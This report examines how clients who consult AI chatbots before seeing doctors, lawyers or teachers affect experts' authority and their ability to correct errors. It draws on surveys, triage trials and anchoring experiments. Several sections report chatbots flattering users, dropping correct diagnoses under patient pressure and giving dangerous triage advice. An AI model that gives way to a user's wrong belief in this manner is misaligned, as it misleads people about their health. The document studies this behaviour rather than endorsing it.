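# How clients who consult AI first change the authority of human experts and their power to correct errors

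## Clients who consult AI before they see an expert

Many people now ask an AI chatbot a medical, legal or school question before they ask a doctor, lawyer or teacher, and some arrive at the appointment already believing an answer. Hsu Kuo-feng, a spine doctor in Taiwan, has described one such visit. A new patient with numbness in the leg brought an MRI report and about 15 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, with the main points highlighted. The patient thought the chatbot had found the cause, wanted treatment to match, and resisted further questions and a physical examination. Hsu compared the visit to ordering at a drive-through. This second-hand account comes from 中央社's *拿15頁ChatGPT看診！AI比醫師可信？* (2026), a company's text that retells press reports and was distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency. It omits how the visit ended.

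A doctor in that position can correct the patient's belief if it is wrong, adopt it, or go along with the request without sharing the belief. The question here is how often experts respond in each of these ways. "Client" means anyone who seeks an expert's judgement, including patients, legal clients, pupils and parents. An AI-primed client is one who has consulted an AI assistant about the matter before seeing the expert. A seeded belief is a belief about the case that the client got from the assistant and brings to the expert, and it may well be right.

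### How many people ask AI first

KFF (2026), a US health-policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for advice on physical or mental health in the past year. By comparison, 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Sixteen percent had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care.

In KFF's survey, 29% of adults had consulted AI about physical health, and 58% of them said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. So about 17% of all adults took a physical complaint to AI and then to a professional. Roughly 12% consulted AI but did not follow up, and the share was 21% among adults under 30. Of those who had asked AI about mental health, only 42% went on to see a professional.

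A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June found a similar total, with 34% using chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. But 22% use them to learn more about a diagnosis that a doctor has already given, so the order of consultation is often mixed. Someone who checks a doctor's diagnosis with a chatbot may arrive at the follow-up visit already influenced by its answer. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that over half of recent users turned to AI because they prefer to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor.

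Adults' use of chatbots for health information is growing quickly. In 2024, KFF found that 17% of adults used them for this at least once a month. By 2026, the figure in a KFF poll was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

The companies' own counts are much larger because they cover the whole world and every sort of health question. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or at least 200 million people. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. Those totals include people planning meals or trying to understand a lab result, and nobody outside the company can say what fraction had an appointment coming up.

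*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of its AI assistant, used a narrower count. It sampled a million conversations and kept only those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% qualified, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness. Some users said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

The best figures for law are British. JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people through an online panel in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Members of an online panel probably use chatbots more than the public does, so the true share may be lower. Only 6% of the chatbot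 users relied on AI alone. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) connects this with anecdotal reports that advice services are struggling with the volume of AI-generated paperwork their clients bring in.

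Some of the 233 people already had lawyers and used the chatbot to check on them. One was unimpressed to learn that a solicitor handling a property purchase had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

None of these surveys asked about pupils or parents who take a chatbot's view to a teacher. Teaching has the least evidence of the three professions on almost every point.

Clients who use AI instead of seeing an expert give experts no chance to correct them. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida man who suffered a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. Generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts, according to a 2026 study by Shah and Levy.

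### Why clients believe experts at all

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality, or whether it was needed, even after receiving it. For example, a patient who takes an antibiotic for a sore throat and feels better four days later cannot tell whether the throat would have healed anyway or whether a cheaper drug would have worked. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats healthcare as the standard case and also lists car repair, computer repair, financial advice and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. Legal advice fits too, because a client who loses in court seldom knows whether a better lawyer would have won.

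Clients cannot check an expert's work, so they trust the expert instead. Licences, professional codes and the threat of negligence suits give them some reason to do so. This trust gives the expert epistemic authority, which means that clients accept a judgement because the expert gave it. A patient who trusts a doctor, for example, does not weigh each of the doctor's reasons, and usually could not.

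Experts also have legal authority, which does not depend on what their clients think of them. The state or an institution allows doctors to prescribe, lawyers to file court papers on someone else's behalf, and teachers to award marks. Chatbots lack these powers. Chen and colleagues note that a California law signed in October 2025 bars AI companies from using words or design features that imply that a licensed professional is providing the care.

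Hsu's patient came to the clinic because a chatbot cannot treat a spine, but had no interest in the doctor's opinion of what was wrong with it. "Drive-through" is a fair description, because the expert can still act but has lost the standing to decide what should be done.

That is not always a loss for the client. Clients have to take credence goods on trust, and an expert who knows that the client cannot check the work can sell too much of it. Chen and colleagues cite several field studies, in markets such as taxi rides and repairs, in which experts behaved better once the gap in information narrowed. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Some studies found that patients who are doctors themselves receive less unnecessary treatment than ordinary patients, while others found little difference. Consulting AI first might therefore help protect clients from being sold services they don't need.

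The comparison with doctor-patients is limited because a doctor who falls ill can judge the advice on offer, while most people who consult a chatbot cannot. For them, the chatbot's advice is a credence good like the expert's, meaning that they cannot check its quality even after receiving it. When the two disagree, they have to choose by signs that a layperson can read, such as which of them explained more, sounded surer or had more time.

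### How a chatbot's answer differs from a page of search results

Clients were bringing printouts to experts long before ChatGPT, and studies have looked at patients who searched the web first. Older search engines returned a list of pages written for a general audience. Patients had to choose among the pages, notice where they disagreed, and guess which one applied, and this work left them room to doubt what they had found.

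A chatbot chooses an explanation for the user. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), an explainer for Australian doctors, David Fraile-Navarro, a researcher who trained as a GP, says that AI supplies a full explanation, right or wrong, where a search engine supplied links. People tell the chatbot their history and what doctors have already ruled out, and its answer takes that into account. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had also uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

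The chatbot's answer is also reasoned and fluent. It moves from symptoms to cause, much like a specialist's letter, and the client can keep asking questions until no objection is left. If a question presupposes its answer, the chatbot may repeat that answer and add arguments for it. Anthropic measured something close to this in Claude with an automatic classifier for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. The classifier flagged 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and 18% of those in which users pushed back against what Claude had written. A client who has argued with a chatbot for 15 pages may therefore bring the expert a better-worded version of a belief that is partly the client's own.

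AI answers often end with a recommendation. Developers place some limits on this. The version of OpenAI's guidelines that Chen and colleagues cite called for its models to give information rather than definitive medical advice, and to include disclaimers sending people to licensed professionals. But when Chen and colleagues read the logs of a chatbot that patients used before visits to a Chinese hospital, they found that it recommended diagnostic tests almost without reservation, while it attached warnings to most mentions of medicines. A patient who has read such an answer arrives with a test to ask for as well as a theory about what is wrong.

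Searching the web now differs less from consulting AI, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their links. KFF points out that much of the public may be getting AI-generated health information without looking for it. Those people will not think they have consulted AI, and would say no if a doctor asked.

### Four steps from a wrong belief to a correction

How often the client's belief is wrong depends on the assistant, the question and how the client phrases it. When the belief is wrong, an expert's knowledge can help the client only if four things happen.

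Clients have to disclose a belief they got from AI before an expert can correct it, and many do not. Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinical academic in Adelaide interviewed by InSight+, could remember only one patient who had volunteered that they had used AI. That patient had uploaded photographs of a skin lesion and been correctly advised to see a GP and ask for a referral for a biopsy. Kirkpatrick's patients are quite open about their AI use when asked directly. An undisclosed belief can still do damage, because it affects which symptoms the client thinks are worth mentioning.

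Next, the expert has to detect the error, which requires evidence that did not come through the chatbot. In the Taiwanese case, the expert needed to check the exact location of the numbness, muscle strength and reflexes, because an abnormality on a scan may have nothing to do with the symptom. The patient refused the examination, which could have shown the belief to be wrong. Fraile-Navarro suggests reading the chatbot conversation with the patient, as another source of evidence, to see what the patient typed.

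An expert who disagrees with the AI's answer has to say so, which takes time and may lose the client's goodwill. Kirkpatrick warns that a dismissive response makes rapport hard to build, and recommends telling patients that AI can be a useful starting point. That is sensible advice, but a patient who hears only the polite part may go home thinking that the doctor agreed with the AI.

Last, the client has to accept the correction. Lawyers complain about this step in particular. In Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas*, the employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz describes clients who believe, after using ChatGPT, that they have "a killer case", and the injury lawyer S. Randall Hood says the mismatch between AI's advice and the attorney's makes people disbelieve their attorney. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of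 a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the Florida internist Jason Goldman on patients who answer a recommendation with "Let me go ask AI". Other patients have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication, even though their doctors had given them the right advice. These are anecdotes from annoyed professionals, who have little reason to remember the clients who accepted correction.

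Because the four steps happen in sequence, moderate losses at each compound into a large one. If each step succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, the client would end up with a corrected belief in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% figure is hypothetical, but because losses compound, a test of experts' knowledge, which measures only whether they can detect an error, will overstate how many clients leave with the right answer.

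### Correction, deference and accommodation

When a client brings an expert a wrong belief that came from an AI and the expert does not correct it, the expert may have failed in either of two ways, which are easy to confuse. For example, the chatbot might have attributed the patient's numb leg to a bulging disc when the real cause is a nerve pinched at the knee.

Correction occurs when the doctor examines the leg, finds the pinched nerve and tells the patient that the disc is not to blame. In deference, the expert adopts the seeded belief as a judgement about what is true, as when the doctor reads the 15 pages, finds them persuasive and records the disc as the diagnosis. In accommodation, the expert acts on the client's wish without necessarily sharing the belief behind it, as when the doctor still suspects the knee but orders another scan of the spine because the patient insists. A lawyer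 accommodates by sending a threatening letter that the client drafted with AI, while privately thinking the claim hopeless.

An expert can agree with an AI without deferring to it. A GP who looks at a skin lesion, independently judges that it needs a biopsy and makes the referral has not deferred to anyone, even if the patient got the same recommendation from ChatGPT the night before.

Deference and accommodation need different remedies. A doctor prone to deference might do better by settling on a diagnosis before hearing the patient's theory. That wouldn't help a doctor who accommodates, because this doctor already has the right diagnosis and gives way for other reasons, such as a full waiting room, fear of a complaint, or the thought that the patient will go elsewhere.

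An expert may order a scan because the client persuaded them it was needed, or only to accommodate the client, and the file can look the same either way. In the Chinese hospital that Chen and colleagues studied, patients' access to a chatbot changed prescriptions and test orders mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and hardly at all among those who stressed strict authority. This pattern suggests accommodation, but it would also appear if the more open doctors had been persuaded. Researchers can't distinguish the two from records of prescriptions and tests alone, so they also need to find out what the doctors believed.

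## How often the client's belief is wrong, and when a second judgement helps

An expert who gives way to a client does no harm if the client is right, so the harm from deference and accommodation depends on how often the belief the client got from AI is wrong. In tests of AI advice, that error rate varies greatly depending on who types the prompts.

### Chatbots tested alone and in the hands of lay users

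Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, ran the best-known trial with colleagues. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual source, typically a search engine. Lin summarises the results for family doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. When the researchers typed in the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots named the right condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. When the participants typed, the figures dropped to 34% and 44%, no better than in the control group.

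Participants often left out details that the diagnosis depended on, and small changes in wording changed the advice. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean describes two people who told a chatbot about the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot told the one who mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room at once. It told the other, who did not use those words, to take aspirin and stay home, whereas a doctor would have asked how bad the headache was.

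Lin does not name the three chatbots. OpenAI told Riddle that the trial had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since dealt with some of the problems. The participants had also only read about the symptoms they described, and someone who has had a pain for a week may describe it better. Still, the gap between 95% and 34% is too large for the chatbots' medical knowledge to explain, and better models will close it only if they get better at asking questions.

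Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service without lay users. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance. In January they submitted all 960 versions to the service, which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The service judged 93% of the semi-urgent cases correctly, but it understated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies and overstated it in 65% of its responses to trivial complaints.

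News reports widely repeated the 52% figure, but it is based on only four of the 60 descriptions, the ones that were unambiguous emergencies. These four covered two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each written with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service sent every patient to the emergency department.

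David Fraile-Navarro, quoted earlier on AI self-diagnosis, later gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81.8% of their answers in the original format fell within the range the physicians had accepted. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses when they had to answer with a letter. When they could answer in ordinary prose, the rate was 50%, but all of the answers scored as too low told the patient to get care the same day, which was only one level below the correct one. A patient who got that advice would have been in much less danger than the 50% suggests.

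Other tests of recent models find fewer dangerous errors, though with large differences between products. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8, and Grok 4.1 underrated 11. Users have little chance of spotting the bad answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots underrated 23 psychiatric emergencies and gave high confidence ratings to all 23, as they did to nearly all their other answers.

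AI models thus seem to give an unsuitable triage recommendation about one time in five when a medical problem is described completely and in good order, and they may do a good deal worse with a layperson's own description. In law, researchers have given exam-style tests to models alone, including one on Colombian law in which the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but few studies resemble Bean's trial. Neither kind of study seems to exist for the questions that parents and pupils take to teachers.

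### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

Many people already have a suspicion when they open a chatbot, and they ask about it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated such patients using 1,273 cases from the American medical licensing exam. In one version, a language model playing the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, it favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, stressing the symptoms that fitted and playing down the rest without hiding them. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose among four answers.

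All six main models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% correct to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, no better than guessing, and in 81% of its errors it chose the diagnosis the patient favoured. But o1-mini, an early model designed to reason before answering, lost only about two points.

These models are old. In October 2026, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine others, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models that most Claude and ChatGPT users would have used at the time. Their simulated patient gave the full case at the start, then repeated a wrong belief for three turns without adding symptoms or test results, so any change of diagnosis was a response to pressure. On average, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2%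 of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one. For these close diagnoses, Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Some of the open models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Counting only the conversations in which the model adopted the patient's view understates the damage. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, mostly for a third condition that nobody had proposed. On the exam cases, both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy under this pressure. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may be worse than users would get with reasoning on. The small loss for o1-mini also suggests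 this, although some researchers suspect that reasoning also helps a model find arguments for what the user wants to hear.

Simulated patients are more stubborn than most real ones, and both teams had them use medical terms that few patients know. Milder pressure has less effect. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a line such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious, the advice shifted in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% without one, and nearly all the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable.

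Manoranjan and colleagues open their paper with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. His son went to two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment, agreed to it too late and died of the cancer.

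An expert should therefore give little weight to a chatbot's agreement with a diagnosis that the patient typed in. Reading the conversation, as Fraile-Navarro advises, shows who suggested the diagnosis first, but relying on it may make the expert's own diagnosis less accurate. In the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, o1-mini was right in 85% of cases when it questioned the biased patients itself, but in only 64% to 76% when it worked from the transcript of another model's conversation with them, depending on which model that was. The simulation didn't test doctors, but a doctor who relies on a 15-page transcript instead of questioning the patient could lose accuracy in the same way.

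### The arithmetic of a second judgement

Whether consulting AI first makes the final answer better or worse depends on four quantities. Let e be the chance that the seeded belief is wrong. Let r be the expert's accuracy when the belief is right, and c the catch rate, which is the expert's accuracy when the belief is wrong. Let a be the accuracy of the same expert with a client who has not asked an AI. The belief is right in a share 1 − e of cases, and the expert gets a fraction r of those right. It is wrong in a share e, and the expert gets a fraction c of those right. So

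final accuracy = (1 − e)r + ec

Priming helps when this is larger than a. Since a is the same as (1 − e)a + ea, the condition becomes

(1 − e)(r − a) > e(a − c)

The left side is the gain from correct beliefs steering the expert towards the right answer, and the right side is the loss from wrong beliefs steering the expert away from it.

The numbers in this example are invented. An expert is right 80% of the time with unprimed clients (a = 0.80), 92% of the time when the client brings a correct belief (r = 0.92), and 55% of the time when the client brings a wrong one (c = 0.55). If one belief in five is wrong (e = 0.20), the results for 1,000 clients are as follows.

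| | AI right (800 clients) | AI wrong (200 clients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right, client unprimed | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Expert right, client primed | 736 | 110 | 846 |
| Expert wrong, client unprimed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Expert wrong, client primed | 64 | 90 | 154 |

Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.846, so the average client is better off for having asked the AI. But the cases in which the AI is wrong and the expert fails to put it right go up from 40 to 90, or from 4% of all cases to 9%. (The 40 unprimed clients had no AI belief to correct. They are the clients whom the AI would have misled and whom the expert got wrong anyway.)

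Priming stops helping when e reaches (r − a)/(r − c), which here is 0.12/0.37, or about 0.32. Some measured error rates are below that threshold and others are above it. The six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested were outside the accepted range about 18% of the time. In Bean's trial, about two-thirds of the people using a chatbot failed to identify the condition, although some of them may have had no firm belief, which would mislead an expert less than a wrong one. A patient's own suspicion can also raise a model's error rate above the threshold. In the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was wrong in 30.5% of cases with a neutral patient and in 52.5% with a biased one.

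### Why accuracy can rise while the check gets weaker

Overall accuracy counts all 1,000 clients, but the expert's value as a check depends only on the 200 whose beliefs were wrong. An expert who becomes more willing to agree with clients will do better with the 800 who were right and worse with the 200, and overall accuracy will improve as long as the first group is much larger.

The effect gets stronger as AI gets better. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to e = 0.10, and experts, who now seldom see a wrong belief, relax until they catch only one in ten (c = 0.10). Accuracy is then 0.838, still above the 0.80 that the expert manages alone. Yet 9% of all clients leave with an AI error that the expert has missed, the same share as before the model improved. A clinic that tracked only its share of correct diagnoses would have no reason to worry. It would discover how weak the check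 had become only if it looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, or if a faulty update to the model suddenly made those cases common.

The table also uses the same accuracy for an unprimed expert whether the AI is right or wrong. This is doubtful, because cases that mislead a chatbot are often hard for people too. If the unprimed expert were right in only 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 85% of the others, overall accuracy would still be 80%. But without priming, the expert would give wrong answers to 80 of the 200 clients the AI misleads, and priming would raise that number only to 90. Most of the harm attributed to priming in the first version of the table would therefore have happened without it.

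*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the overlap between the errors of clinicians and those of language models, gives reasons to expect their errors to differ. Doctors make more mistakes when they are exhausted and overrate diagnoses they have met recently, while models invent facts and change their answers when the same information comes in a different order. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. The paper concludes that hospitals have to measure the overlap by testing doctors and models on the same cases. An experiment on priming also has to measure it, so it needs a group of experts who judge those cases without hearing what the AI said.

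### When the expert should defer

An expert who always adopts the client's belief has r = 1 and c = 0, and so is right as often as the AI, with accuracy 1 − e. Whenever 1 − e is greater than a, always deferring to the AI is more accurate than ignoring it and judging independently, even if the expert cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Some doctors diagnose less accurately than chatbots. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* compared the two in the Chinese province of Henan using standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to many doctors. The actors presented either asthma or unstable angina, a warning sign of a heart attack, to primary care physicians and to two chatbots. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 30.6% of 248 visits. ChatGPT-4o was correct 76.2% of the time and DeepSeek R1 87.5%. For asthma alone, the physicians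 were correct in fewer than 5% of visits.

With those figures, AI-primed clients would help even if the doctors caught none of their errors. With c = 0, final accuracy is (1 − e)r, or 0.762r for ChatGPT-4o. This exceeds the doctors' unaided accuracy of 0.306 if r, the rate at which they accept a correct diagnosis from the client, is above about 0.40, so it would be bad advice to tell such doctors to be wary of what patients have read.

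The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots. It covers two conditions, and the actors had memorised a detailed history, whereas the people in Bean's trial left things out. The chatbots also ordered more unnecessary tests. Physicians ordered such tests in a third of visits, and in one analysis the chance was 43 percentage points higher for ChatGPT-4o and 48 points higher for DeepSeek R1. A doctor could reasonably accept the chatbot's diagnosis but refuse its list of tests. Andrew Parsons, a physician, makes a similar distinction in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), arguing that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options.

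Whether deferring to the client makes an expert more accurate also depends on which AI the client asked. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency ratings that nurses and two chatbots gave to children in an emergency department with the physicians' ratings. The physicians' ratings matched ChatGPT-4o's in 76.1% of cases, the nurses' in 53.1% and Grok 3's in 47.0%. On these figures, a nurse would agree with the physicians more often by following a parent who had asked ChatGPT, but less often by following one who had asked Grok. The nurse may not know which chatbot the parent used, because the parent may say only that they "asked AI".

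The same reasoning applies to whether a client who already has the AI's answer should also see the expert. The expert corrects a wrong belief in a fraction ec of cases and talks the client out of a correct one in a fraction (1 − e)(1 − r). In the worked example these are 11% and 6.4%, so the visit is worth making for the diagnosis alone. If r and c stay the same and the AI's error rate falls below about 13%, the expert talks clients out of correct beliefs more often than they correct wrong ones. The client may still need a prescription or an examination, but an expert who wants to improve the diagnosis then has to be more selective about when to overrule the AI.

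Specialists can separate an AI's good advice from its errors, at least when they have time to check. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, an experimental medical model. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually spotted them and made fewer errors overall with its help. Such help does not always produce a visible benefit, however. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had a language model's help and for 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the difference favoured the group with the model but was too small to distinguish from chance. In both trials, the experts got the advice directly from software, not from a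 client who already believed it.

### When the expert's AI makes the same mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the expert's knowledge comes from somewhere other than the client's chatbot. Suppose instead that half the experts check the client's belief by asking the same model. If the model gave the client a wrong answer, it will often repeat the error, and the expert may take the repetition for confirmation. If these experts catch only 30% of wrong beliefs while the rest still catch 55%, the average catch rate falls to 0.425. With e = 0.20, the errors that experts miss rise from 9% of cases to 11.5%. Accuracy falls from 0.846 to 0.821 if r stays the same, but experts who ask the model may well become better at recognising correct beliefs, which would raise r and hide the loss.

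Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using another company's model helps an expert avoid this less than it should. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set of 349 models and questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. An expert who picks the best available alternative to the client's chatbot is therefore likely to pick one that makes similar mistakes.

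*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models on picking the better of two answers, supports the same conclusion. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini, so changing company made no real difference. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download. However, the open-weight models were less accurate, so an expert who used one would face fewer shared errors but more errors overall.

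If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will be wrong in 20% of the cases where the first is wrong. With a correlation of 0.42, it will be wrong in about 54% of them (0.20 + 0.42 × 0.80). If the two models also give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as in the work of Kim and colleagues, the expert's model will repeat the client's error in about a third of the cases where the client is wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from two different kinds of test, neither of them medical.

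*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Any two sensible forecasters would show some of this correlation, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of the overlap counts as excessive depends on what it is compared with. If a question has one very tempting wrong option, many models will choose it even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' errors on each question to estimate how much agreement to expect. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, the remaining agreement was modest, averaging roughly 0.09 to 0.17 for different groups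 of model pairs, on a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 the maximum. This is the right correction for a researcher who wants to know whether models are becoming alike, but it doesn't help a patient with a nerve pinched at the knee. If the patient's chatbot and the doctor's chatbot both attribute the symptoms to the spine, the harm is the same whether the models share training data or the spine is the tempting answer.

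The closest medical evidence comes from *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of difficult real cases, many involving X-rays and decisions about surgery. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the seven AI systems tested picked the same wrong option. Six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. The set includes only cases that leading models fail, so AI systems presumably share wrong answers less often in everyday cases, but difficult cases are also the ones for which people want a second opinion.

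*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, which was worse than the best model alone. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not show which one to believe. A lawyer who checks a client's AI research against two or three other chatbots has the same problem, and would do better to look up the statute.

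## Laboratory experiments: experts given a wrong suggestion

The worked example above assumed that experts reach the right answer in 55% of the cases where the client's belief is wrong. Researchers can measure this kind of catch rate by giving experts written cases with known answers and attaching wrong suggestions to some of them. In the experiments below, the suggestion comes from a colleague, a case note or software rather than a client, so the results show how much a wrong suggestion sways experts when no one present wants it to be true.

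### Suggestions from colleagues and case notes

Anchoring is the influence of an early suggestion on a later judgement, whoever made the suggestion. Two Dutch experiments measured it with a simple design. In one of them, reported in *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 24 residents (doctors training in a speciality) six written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis to accept or reject. Three of the suggestions were wrong. On average, the residents accepted 74% of the right suggestions and rejected 47% of the wrong ones, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

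Later that year, the same team gave eight cases to 38 residents in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*. Each case had a suggested diagnosis at the top, and the residents had 75 seconds to agree or disagree with it. One wrong suggestion was Legionnaires' disease for a patient with pneumococcal pneumonia. The average scores imply that the residents rejected about 59% of the wrong suggestions. The paper's discussion gives a worse figure, with 52% accepted, which does not fit its scores. In a pilot, 15 similar doctors had diagnosed the same cases without suggestions, which allows a rough comparison.

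| Share of correct answers | No suggestion | With a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Four cases with a right suggestion | 70% | 80% |
| Four cases with a wrong suggestion | 82% | 59% |

A right suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one subtracted about 23. By the reasoning of the previous section, such suggestions would help on average if fewer than about 30% were wrong. That is close to the 32% in the invented example, though it comes from eight cases and 53 doctors. The 59% may also overstate how well the residents did, because a resident who rejects Legionnaire's disease has not necessarily thought of pneumococcus.

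Unfamiliarity with the diseases does not explain the result, because the residents reported more experience with the diseases that the researchers had wrongly suggested than with those they had correctly suggested. Familiarity may even make a wrong suggestion more convincing, since doctors find a disease more plausible when they have seen it often.

The team mainly wanted to know whether a run of good suggestions makes doctors careless. Half the residents saw the four right suggestions first, and half saw the four wrong ones first. Those who started with the right suggestions rejected an average of 2.53 of the four wrong ones, compared with 2.16 for those who started with the wrong ones. The difference could easily be chance, and it was the opposite of what the team expected. This is only weak evidence against the worry that experts will relax as AI gets better, because seeing four cases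 in five minutes is very different from using a chatbot that is nearly always right for a year.

A third Dutch experiment found no loss of accuracy. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) wrote six cases as letters from a GP to an emergency department and analysed the answers of 39 medical interns, aged 24 on average. The interns were right in 47% of cases when the letter gave only the complaint, in 59% when the GP suggested the right diagnosis, and in 56% when the GP suggested a wrong one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

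The interns took about two minutes over each case and had to name a diagnosis themselves, which demands more thought than agreeing or disagreeing in 75 seconds. Staal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that beginners reason step by step because they have seen too few patients to recognise a pattern at a glance. The results also varied widely between cases. With a twisted ovary, half the interns were right when the GP had suggested it, but only 13% were right when the GP had suggested appendicitis. With a skin infection of the leg, a wrong suggestion of a blood clot seemed to help, as 73% were right, against 31% with no suggestion. Only 11 to 16 interns saw each version of a case, so these differences may be due to chance.

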